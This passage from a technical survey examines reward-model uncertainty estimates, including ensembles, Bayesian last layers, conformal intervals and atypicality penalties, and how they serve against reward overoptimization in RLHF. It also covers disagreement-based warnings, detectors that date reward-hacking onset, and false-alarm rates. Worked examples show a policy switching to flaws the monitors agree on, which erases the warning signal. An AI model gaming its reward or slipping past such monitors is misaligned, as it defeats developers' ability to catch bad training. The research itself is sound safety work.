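The guarantee assumes that the features are fixed and known. Training a neural reward model usually changes its features as well as the weights, and nobody can search through all the networks that would fit the labels, so in practice the bound becomes an estimate that may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they regard penalties that keep the policy near its starting point as a rough substitute.

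### Distance in the reward model's features

A neural reward model computes a long list of numbers for each answer and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat these last-layer features as if they were fixed and ask how well the training data determine the weights. Their uncertainty estimate is

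U = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all training answers

where e is the list of features for an answer, b sets the overall size and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible.

Suppose there are only two features. Ten thousand training answers have the first and four have the second, each with a value of 1, and no answer has both. Ignoring λ, M is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 4. A new answer with only the first feature has an uncertainty of b/√10,000 = 0.01b, and one with only the second has b/√4 = 0.5b. The estimate is therefore large for answers whose features were rare in training.

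Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward model's error is at most U plus a constant if the network is infinitely wide, which real networks are not, and meets a further technical condition. The formula also depends on how often a feature appears, but preference labels give information only about features that differ within a pair. If both answers in every pair begin with a greeting, greetings count as familiar in M, even though the labels give no information about how a greeting should affect the reward.

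The estimate takes little compute. A developer can calculate M⁻¹ once and reuse it for every answer. With 4,096 features, each new answer then takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with billions for every token when running a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

To use the estimate in training, the researchers let an imagined opponent choose the weights within the plausible range that make the policy look worst compared with a set of reference answers. If g is the policy's average features minus the reference answers' average features, the quantity to maximize is

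average score − average score of the reference answers − b√(gᵀ M⁻¹ g) − KL penalty

This is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. In the example, suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, one with +1 on the rare feature and the other with −1. Each answer alone would get a penalty of 0.5b. But if the weight on that feature is too high, the reward model overrates the first answer by as much as it underrates the second, so their average score is right. The rare feature averages 0 across the two answers, and if it also averages 0 across the reference answers, it adds nothing to the penalty.

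In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the estimated uncertainty rose during reinforcement learning as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with this gap, and using five models did not help. Both the uncertainty and the gap tend to grow with training steps, so their rising together doesn't show that the estimate can identify the overrated answers within one batch. Gold reward fell under ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed high with the new method.

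The researchers then trained reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 together with human judges to compare the resulting policies. The table shows wins and losses for the first method named in each row, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Assistant replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against ordinary training | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
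| Per-answer penalty against penalty from three smaller models | 39.5% to 31.0% | 64% to 26% |
| Full method against ordinary training | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| Full method against ordinary training with reference answers | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| Full method against the same method without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

Much of the improvement on summaries came from the high-quality reference answers for that task. The first row better isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate, and its margins are smaller. All the figures for assistant replies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 comparisons. With a sample of that size, a margin of 6.5 points could easily be due to chance.

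### Bayesian estimates for the last layer

A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it with the labels. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is hard to calculate exactly, so researchers often use the Laplace approximation. The version in *RewardUQ* has three steps.

1. Freeze the features, and assume before seeing any labels that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero.
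2. Find the most probable weights given the labels. This is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.
3. Replace the posterior with a normal distribution centered on these weights, whose spread matches how sharply the posterior falls off around them.

An answer's uncertainty is then √(eᵀ H⁻¹ e), where

H = λI + the sum of p(1 − p)(e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ over the labeled pairs

This has the same form as the feature distance, but it uses the differences between the two answers' features, so a greeting that appears in both answers doesn't count as familiar. The factor p(1 − p) gives more influence to pairs whose outcome is less certain. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to be preferred and about 0.01 when one has a 99% chance. *RewardUQ* drops this factor to save computation.

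The method needs one output layer and one matrix. It scored highest in most settings in the *RewardUQ* comparison, though a multi-head ensemble beat it when the training data was from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Like the feature distance and multi-head ensembles, the method can't detect errors in the features.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to build intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models that predict numerical ratings.

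1. Train the model to output quantiles of the rating instead of a single score. The quantiles divide the range of possible ratings into bands with equal probability. The median serves as the reward.
2. For each held-out answer, find the smallest number of bands that covers its actual rating, always using the narrowest block of neighboring bands.
3. With 99 held-out answers and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest of these numbers and call it m.
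4. For a new answer, the interval is the narrowest block of m bands.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among theirs. It therefore falls within the first 90 ranks at least 90% of the time, and when it does, the interval contains the true rating.

This guarantee needs no assumption about the network, but it requires the new answer to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change any probability. Answers from an optimized policy don't meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over answers, so the intervals could be right 99% of the time for ordinary answers and 50% of the time for unusual ones. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual answers, but it assumes that the model has learned nearly correct quantiles.

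The width of an interval mainly reflects how much the ratings of similar answers vary, so it detects contested answers better than unfamiliar ones. The method also needs ratings of single answers, which ordinary preference data don't contain. Once the model is trained, producing the intervals takes almost no extra computation.

Pan and colleagues propose using the intervals in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In their example, a wordy, unhelpful answer scores 20.0, a good brief one scores 8.0, and the group of four averages 9.0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the wordy answer an advantage of 1.66 and the brief one −0.15, so training reinforces the worse answer.

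Their remedy treats an interval's width as a measure of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance to get the "signal" variance, and multiplies each advantage by signal / (signal + noise). The rewards in the illustration have a variance of about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the wordy answer and 4 for each of the others. The average noise variance is then 28, which leaves a signal variance of about 16. The wordy answer's advantage falls to 0.38, but the brief answer's becomes −0.20, slightly worse than before, because the inflated score still raises the group average. The formula also calculates noise from the interval's full width when it should use half, which makes the noise variance four times too large if the noise is normally distributed.

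The experiments test only how well the methods predict ratings on held-out test sets, although the abstract reports less reward hacking. For each method, the researchers kept the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
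| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Conformal intervals | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The new method outperformed the best earlier method on all three datasets, though by small margins. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work and warn that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

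### Coverage in best-of-n sampling

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how far an imperfect reward model can take any method that selects among sampled answers. Their results depend on two quantities. One is ε, the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on the initial policy's answers to the prompt. The other is the coverage coefficient

C = average of π*(y) / π₀(y), over answers y drawn from π*

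where π* is a good policy that the developer would like to match and π₀ is the initial policy. If π* gives only the best 1% of the initial policy's answers, each is 100 times likelier than before, so C = 100. A high C means poor coverage.

The average error can be small even when errors on rare answers are large. If all of the proxy's squared error falls on that best 1%, the typical error there is 10ε, which is √C × ε. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method falls short of π* by at least a quarter of √C × ε on some problems, regardless of how many answers it samples.

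For best-of-n sampling with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most roughly

C × log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. In some problems the loss does grow this way, and even the best n leaves a loss of around ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.001, that is 0.01, ten times ε. Best-of-n comes close to the theoretical limit when no answer has a ratio π*(y) / π₀(y) much greater than C, the average ratio. The 1% example meets this condition, because the ratio is 100 for every answer that π* gives.

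Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's initial probability by max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is the score, β controls the caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below λ are never returned. Above λ, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas the ideal policy under a KL penalty uses an exponential multiplier. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the linear rule can make no answer more than 11 times likelier, so a rare answer with an inflated score stays rare. With the same β, the exponential multiplier is about 22,000 times larger for an answer scoring 1 than for an answer scoring 0.

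With a suitable β, the method's loss is within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, and sampling more answers never raises it above the guaranteed level. The theorem holds for any type of reward model, including neural networks. But the best β depends on C and ε, and measuring ε requires true ratings.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the initial one. C is at least the exponential of the KL divergence between the good policy and the initial policy. At 10 nats, C is at least 22,000 and √C is at least about 148, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is well below 0.01. Wang and colleagues' policies moved more than 100 nats during reinforcement learning, which is too far for this kind of guarantee to be useful in practice.

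### A penalty for atypical answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalizes individual answers instead. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a program for reaching situations it predicts badly.

1. Sample the policy's answers to a set of training prompts. No labels are needed.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
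3. For a new answer, measure the predictor's squared error. It should be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

The penalty takes about as much computation as the score. It measures how unusual an answer is for the policy, which can differ from how unusual it is relative to the reward model's preference data, because that data may not have come from the policy.

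The researchers sampled up to 512 answers (n) per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. They also tested it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
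|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which is stronger evidence that the reward model was weak than that the penalty can correct it. The most typical answer is a good choice when the policy is usually right, but when that answer is wrong, the penalty favors it over an unusual correct one.

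Part of the effect may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. If many high-scoring answers lacked a readable final answer, a simple format check might achieve some of the same improvement.

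A more accurate predictor did not detect atypical answers better. Larger predictors halved the average error but gave accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2% at n = 512, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also reproduces the representations of unusual answers. When the predictor imitated a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The researchers prove that the penalty improves on best-of-n, but only for linear rewards and under strong assumptions.

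### How RewardUQ compares the methods

*RewardUQ* evaluates four methods: ensembles of output layers, ensembles of low-rank adapters, the Bayesian last layer and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout repeatedly switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output changes. Each method puts an interval around every answer's score. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two answers in a pair don't overlap.

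Good estimates make correct predictions confident and wrong ones unconfident. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, confidently on 400 of them, and wrong on 200, confidently on 40. The ranking score is

confident and right / (right + α × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + α × right)

With α = 0, the measure compares only the rates of confidence, here 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and ignores how often the model is right. With α = 1, it is the difference between the two confident groups' shares of all pairs, 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. The study uses α = 0.2, which gives 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.365.

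Two other measures assess calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies. The expected calibration error groups similar predictions. If a group's average prediction is 70% and the predicted winner wins 60% of the time, the error for that group is 0.10. The bound calibration error counts only win rates that fall outside the predicted intervals. An upper bound of 65% for answers that win 70% of the time adds 0.05. Very wide intervals would have no bound error, but they would leave no confident predictions, so their ranking score would be 0.

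The researchers trained the methods on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Models that started from Skywork reward models, already trained on about 26 million pairs, usually did better than those that started from general-purpose Qwen models. The difference was largest for the Bayesian method and the output-layer ensemble, which keep the features frozen. Larger models were more accurate, but the gains in ranking score shrank as size increased, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

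Expected calibration error was similar across methods and mostly below 0.10, partly because the researchers had first discarded settings with poor calibration on validation data. The advice to start from a trained reward model has a drawback when the features are frozen. The uncertainty estimate then covers only what the new output layer learned, so it misses errors that the features retain from earlier training on 26 million pairs.

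### From test sets to optimized answers

Good calibration on RewardBench is weak evidence of good calibration on answers from an optimized policy. The proxy that Dai and colleagues tested was about as accurate on answers with only familiar continuations as on its test set, but about 18 percentage points less accurate on answers with unfamiliar ones. Those answers became more common as training continued. A reward model that was well calibrated on the test set and stayed equally confident on the unfamiliar answers would overstate its accuracy on them by about 18 points.

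Choosing the draft with the highest lower bound can go wrong even when none of the drafts is unfamiliar. A 90% interval that misses equally often on each side has a 5% chance of lying entirely above the true quality. If these misses are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 drafts has an interval that is too high, and choosing the highest lower bound favors that draft. The argument for pessimism requires all 64 bounds to hold at once. For a 95% chance of this, each bound could fail only about 0.08% of the time, and checking such a low rate would take a test set of many thousands of answers. The confidence set of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it limits the weights, and therefore the error on every answer at once, but only if the reward is linear in known features.

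Test sets can still rule out methods, since an estimate that fails on familiar answers is unlikely to work on unfamiliar ones. The tests by Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are better evidence of whether an estimate helps against overoptimization, because they used answers that a policy or a selection rule had optimized and judged them by gold scores or known solutions.

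## Using disagreement and uncertainty as a warning during training

A developer can treat a reward model's uncertainty as a warning, monitoring it during training to decide when to stop or pay for new labels. This leaves the reward unchanged, unlike an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the reward of uncertain answers and so changes what the policy learns.

Most studies test disagreement or uncertainty only as a penalty, by comparing the final gold reward of policies trained with and without it. A higher gold reward doesn't show that the same signal would work as a warning. For example, a penalty that only slowed the policy down would raise the final gold reward of a run that was too long, even if it could not distinguish good answers from bad ones. A useful warning has to appear in runs that overoptimize, early enough to act on, and not in healthy runs.

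### What a test of a warning requires

The researcher must fix the stopping rule before the run, such as "stop when the average variance reaches twice its starting value", because it is easy to find a threshold afterward that the signal crossed near the peak in gold score. The threshold is useful if it also works on the next run, with a different proxy or different data.

Estimating the rates of missed and false alarms takes many runs, some overoptimizing and some healthy. If a rule raises no false alarm in six healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 healthy runs without a false alarm. The rates also need to be measured per run, because a rule with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check would stop 63% of healthy runs over 100 independent checks. Successive checks in a real run are correlated, which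 lowers this figure by an unknown amount.

The researcher also needs to know how far the alarm comes before or after the gold peak. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, gold reward changes little near its peak, so a slightly early or late alarm sacrifices little reward. Stopping at half the peak distance loses 15% of the peak gain, while stopping at twice the distance loses 39%. A developer who saves earlier versions of the policy can correct for a constant lag by going back the same amount each time, but an unpredictable lag is harder to correct.

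### How disagreement changed in three experiments

Coste and colleagues recorded the variance among their five reward models' scores during reinforcement learning. When the policy optimized the mean score, variance almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with 25% label noise. With noisy labels and a variance penalty (λ = 0.1), it rose by only about 20%.

Disagreement responds to optimization, but the experiment does not show whether it rose before, when or after gold reward peaked. The paper plots gold reward separately, against KL divergence, and does not compare its timing with that of disagreement.

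Choosing a threshold from these results would also be hard. Variance started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold chosen on clean data might trigger an alarm at the first step of a noisy run. A threshold based on the relative increase would avoid this, but the relative increase was larger with clean labels. In the best-of-n experiments, optimizing the mean led to overoptimization only with noisy labels. If reinforcement learning followed the same pattern, the relative increase would be larger in the safer setting.

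Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each Reddit post from the policy and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of reward models to measure their agreement. The average correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. It is again unknown whether the drop came before or after the gold score peaked, because they report the larger evaluator's scores only for finished policies.

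The reward models' rankings can also diverge for a harmless reason. If a policy's answers become more alike, they differ less in quality, so the models' errors affect the rankings more. Suppose each model's score is the answer's quality plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. If quality has a variance of 1 among the five answers, the Pearson correlation between two models' scores is 0.8. If that variance shrinks to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.5, although the models are as accurate as before. Eisenstein and colleagues did not separate this effect from growing errors.

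Zhai and colleagues provide the best evidence on timing. They trained one policy against an ordinary adapter ensemble and another against their diverse ensemble, both without an uncertainty penalty, and plotted uncertainty against KL divergence. They describe the policies as overoptimized at a KL divergence of roughly 50 to 100 nats.

The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose too early, climbing steeply between 0 and 50 nats, before the overoptimized range. Its level hardly distinguished answers with high gold rewards from overoptimized ones. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually as optimization continued, which makes it a better indicator. But the researchers report no sudden change at the gold peak, so a developer would still have to know at which level to stop.

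A signal that rises steadily with KL divergence may also provide no information beyond the KL divergence itself. If uncertainty always reached the same level at 50 nats, stopping at that level would be the same as stopping at 50 nats, which requires no ensemble. An ensemble would be worth training only if its signal could distinguish runs that overoptimize at 30 nats from runs that are still improving at 80. None of the three experiments tested whether an alarm could do this.

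### Why a penalty weakens the warning

When developers subtract disagreement from the reward, training favors answers that the reward models score similarly. Some of these answers are good, but others contain errors that none of the models penalize.

Suppose a policy can exploit two flaws, each of which raises the ensemble's mean score by 2 points without improving the answer. The models disagree about the first flaw (variance 4) but nearly agree about the second (variance 0.1). Without a penalty, a policy that exploits each flaw in half of its answers has an average variance of 2.05. If training subtracts λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean score, exploiting the first flaw gains nothing, while exploiting the second still gains 1.95 points. The policy switches to the second flaw, and the average variance drops to 0.1. The policy's answers are no better, but most of the disagreement that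 could have alerted the developer is gone.

When training penalizes disagreement, low disagreement is weak evidence that a policy is not overoptimizing. Zhai and colleagues' penalty kept uncertainty low and eliminated overoptimization. Coste and colleagues' penalty also kept variance low, but in their runs without a KL penalty it only reduced overoptimization. They do not say whether the run with the 20% rise in variance was one of those that still overoptimized. A sharp rise in disagreement would be more informative, because it would mean that the policy was gaining enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

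Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use one measure for both purposes. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps mainly the information relevant to preferences. In this compressed form, they measure how far the policy's answers lie from the initial policy's answers, allowing for how much each number normally varies. An answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than, say, 1% of the time. The warning signal is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers.

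With ordinary reward models, this share was low early in training and then rose sharply. Without gold scores, the researchers used GPT-4 to compare answers and to identify ones that were repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Most of the answers it identified this way were outliers. The 1% level is only nominal, because it assumes normally distributed data and because the researchers discard extreme answers from the initial policy before the test, which can make ordinary answers look unusual.

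Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward. The share of outliers then stayed low throughout training, and they present this as further evidence that the method prevents reward hacking. But a penalty on distance would reduce the number of distant answers whether or not quality improved. GPT-4's comparisons of policies trained with and without the penalty are better evidence. On prompts designed to test harmlessness, the Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it won 28.6% and lost 27.6%.

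A developer who wants to use disagreement as both a penalty and a warning could keep some reward models out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. Training would then not directly reward the policy for keeping their disagreement low. The monitoring models could still share errors with the models in the reward, especially if both were trained on the same labels. The separation would also weaken if the developer kept changing settings and restarting until no alarm occurred, because this would select for runs with low disagreement.

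### Tests that measure timing

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how accurately different detectors locate the start of reward hacking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on answers that a larger model judged against written criteria. The proxy reward was the judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The score without the bonus was the gold standard.

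Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to reward hacking. For each, the researchers defined the onset as the first step at which two smoothed measures passed their thresholds: the gap between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They fixed 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and used the step that most pairs produced. This onset can differ from the gold peak, because the gap can open while the gold score is still rising.

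The detectors were language models that read the training logs but had no access to the gold scores. The table compares the best detector, an agent that could search the logs and run calculations, with a monitor that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
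| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions | Answer format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 86 | None |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | None |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 454 | None |

The agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Its largest error was on the answer format, where the onset itself was uncertain, ranging from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. The monitor missed half the runs and was 146 steps early on another.

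These results show that logs can contain enough information to date the onset, but they don't test a live warning, because the agent had the complete log and could compare early answers with late ones. The test gives no false-alarm rate because all six runs involved reward hacking. Including the two healthy runs could have given a first indication of that rate. None of the detectors used ensemble disagreement.

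It is feasible to test a disagreement threshold on hundreds of training runs. *SimHack* (2026) describes 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, covering 33 training recipes and taking about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 per run. The researchers recorded rewards and any detected reward hacking at every step, then built a simulator that predicts before training when hacking will begin, with a median error of 11.3%. The onset depended on the recipe and on chance during training as well as the model's initial tendency to hack, so a disagreement threshold that works in one run may fail in another. Testing a threshold at this scale would require similar data from runs with reward-model ensembles and gold scores.

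### False alarms and the base rate

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both missed and false alarms, but all its runs are simulated. The simulation models a cloud platform where customers fine-tune language models, and it uses formulas to generate each run's training loss and benchmark score. In the main experiment, 80% of the runs use RLHF. In 60% of those RLHF runs, the benchmark score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then falls. In the other 40%, it keeps rising, apart from noise.

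The EvalStop rule stops an RLHF run after two consecutive declines in an outside signal, the simulated benchmark score. It caught 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A second rule used only the training loss, stopping a run when it had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. That rule caught 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

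The difference follows largely from the simulator's design, in which the benchmark score declines steadily only in overoptimizing runs, while the loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and overoptimizing runs. The results therefore show what would happen if real runs behaved this way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on real training records. The loss-based rule's results are also little evidence about ensemble disagreement, which may be more or less informative than training loss.

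The false-alarm rate could be higher than 24.7% among healthy RLHF runs alone. The paper describes the rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stops. A rule that stops every RLHF run should therefore have a rate of 100%, but its rate is 64.5%, so the healthy runs evidently include other kinds of fine-tuning.

A developer who seldom checks even an outside signal will detect the decline late. EvalStop saved 9.9% of the planned computation when it ran benchmark tests after every 15% of training. The saving rose to 24.1% with tests after every 5% and fell to 0.7% with tests after every 30%. Waiting for three declines instead of two reduced the number of stopped runs from 93 to 57 out of 200.

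The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common overoptimization is. Suppose a developer applies the loss-based rule to 1,000 runs, 200 of which are overoptimizing.

| Runs | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimizing | 77 | 123 | 200 |
| Healthy | 198 | 602 | 800 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

Only 77 of the 275 alarms (28%) are correct. An alarm raises the chance that a run is overoptimizing from 20% to 28%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 17%. The rule stops overoptimizing runs at about 1.6 times the rate of healthy ones, and it would have to stop them at four times the rate for half of the alarms to be correct.

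In the simulation where 20% of the RLHF runs overoptimized, only 21.8% of the loss-based alarms were correct, compared with 89.1% of the EvalStop rule's alarms. The loss-based figure is lower than 28% mainly because RLHF made up 80% of all runs, so only about 16% of all runs overoptimized.

An alarm that is right 28% of the time is a poor reason to stop training, but it could help a developer decide where to collect human labels. If labelers checked the policies from all 275 runs that triggered an alarm, they could find 77 that were overoptimizing, compared with about 55 if they checked 275 runs chosen at random. The other 123 overoptimizing runs would continue unless the developer had another way to find them.

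## What can be detected when no gold signal exists

An alarm during training means that the policy's answers have changed in some way. To decide what to do, the developer also needs to know whether the answers got better or worse, and finding that out usually takes evidence from outside the training run.

### Why internal signals can't settle the question

The argument has four steps.

1. A developer calculates every internal signal from the policy's answers, the models in the run (including their activations) and the existing labels. KL divergence, ensemble disagreement and the proxy score are all signals of this kind.
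2. Two different true rewards can give the same preference probabilities for every labeled pair, yet differ on answers unlike any in the data.
3. The true reward affects the run only through the labels. If two true rewards produce the same labels, then with the same random seeds the reward models, the policy and its answers are also the same.
4. The signal therefore has the same value in both cases, even if the policy improved under one true reward and got worse under the other.

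In the length example, a KL penalty of strength 0.1 produces answers of about 225 words. The preference data contain no answers over 150 words, so beyond that length quality could either keep rising or start falling by 0.02 per word.

| For a 225-word answer | Quality keeps rising | Quality falls after 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's KL divergence (nats) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Proxy score | 4.5 | 4.5 |
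| Disagreement among three reward models | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True quality | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Change from an average initial answer | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The three reward models are the ones introduced earlier, whose scores rise, stay level or fall beyond 150 words. Everything the developer can calculate is the same in both columns, so a rule that stops 90% of such runs when quality falls will also stop 90% when quality rises. A developer who thought the two cases equally likely before the alarm should still think so afterward.

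### Assumptions that connect old answers to new ones

The best objection to this argument is that it would also imply that labels provide no information about any new answer, even another one of 120 words. Yet reward models predict held-out labels much better than chance, which is possible because quality doesn't vary arbitrarily from one answer to the next. Pretraining data also contains a great deal of text about writing, including complaints about padding, which could make one of the two cases more plausible.

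The objection is correct, but it means that a signal is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. One natural assumption is that quality changes smoothly with length. Suppose the developer knows that quality is 3.0 at 150 words and never changes by more than 0.02 per word. Quality at 200 words is then at least 2.0, so the answer is no worse than an average initial one. At 225 words, quality could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, a range that includes the values in both columns of the table. Under the stronger assumption that the slope changes by at most 0.0004 per word, quality must keep rising until at least 200 words. This rules out the sudden turn at 150 words, but nothing in the labels shows that such turns don't happen.

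We could also try to link the ensemble's scores to true quality by assuming that the reward models' errors are independent and average zero. The mean of a large enough ensemble would then equal the true quality. But the ensemble has the same mean in both columns, while the true quality is 4.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. The assumption must therefore be false in at least one column, and we can't tell which from the scores.

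*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which feeds the policy's activations to the reward model, states its smoothness assumption explicitly. The paper bounds the reward model's average error by

√(1 − γ) × C + D × L

where D is how far the distribution of answers has shifted, L limits how quickly the reward can change, C is a constant, and γ measures how closely the activations match ideal ones. With γ = 1 and D = 0, the bound is zero, so the proof assumes that a reward model with ideal activations would make no errors on the initial policy's answers. The ideal activations are those for an answer that people truly prefer. A developer therefore can't calculate γ without already knowing what people prefer.

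The table lists the main assumption that would let a developer treat each signal as a sign of harm.

| Signal | Assumption |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | Quality peaks at about the same distance as in earlier runs |
| Ensemble disagreement | Reward models rarely share an error |
| Feature distance, Bayesian last layer | The true reward is close to a weighted sum of the reward model's features |
| Conformal intervals | New answers come from the same source as the held-out ones |
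| Prediction error on atypical answers | Typical answers are usually better |
| Outliers in compressed features | Good answers resemble the initial policy's in those features |
| Policy activations | New flaws produce activations similar to those of known flaws |

To check any of these assumptions for the new answers, someone has to judge at least some of those answers.

### Leaving the data and doing harm

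A developer can detect that the policy has left the region covered by the data. In the length example, the share of answers over 150 words rises from about 2% to nearly 100%, so reading ten answers is enough to notice the change. A developer can also detect harm within the region by using held-out labels to find where the reward model is wrong. Without one of the assumptions above, however, internal signals can't show whether leaving the region did harm.

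Developers can detect even the departure only in the features they measure. For example, a detector that measures only length would not flag a 120-word answer with an invented citation, because the answer's length is familiar.

False alarms on real improvements are hard to avoid, because a policy has to change to improve. If gold scores are normally distributed, the earlier limit σ√(2K) means that a gain of two standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 2 nats. If few labeled answers include an arithmetic check and a policy learns to add one, its answers will also look unusual.

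In the experiments in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a rule that stopped training at a fixed KL divergence could have stopped the better run first. Reinforcement learning with the paper's method moved policies further from the initial policy than ordinary training did, but the Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge, was 38.2% with the method and 30.2% without it.

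### Two internal signals and their validation

The outlier signal of Miao and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes from a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each answer to 128 or 256 numbers. The distance of an answer from the initial policy's answers is

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the answer's list of numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these lists for the initial policy's answers. If length were the only number, this would be the distance from the average length in standard deviations. A 225-word answer would be 5 standard deviations away, and every answer over 164 words would be an outlier at the 1% level, whether the extra words helped or not.

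In tests of four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 had labeled repetitive, overcautious or off topic were consistently outliers. But outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to such answers, so looking for outliers there would raise more false alarms.

This validation shows that the signal detects three known kinds of bad answer, as judged by GPT-4. A fluent, relevant answer with a false claim meets none of GPT-4's criteria for a bad answer. The bottleneck may also remove the information needed to detect a new flaw, because it mainly keeps information relevant to the existing labels.

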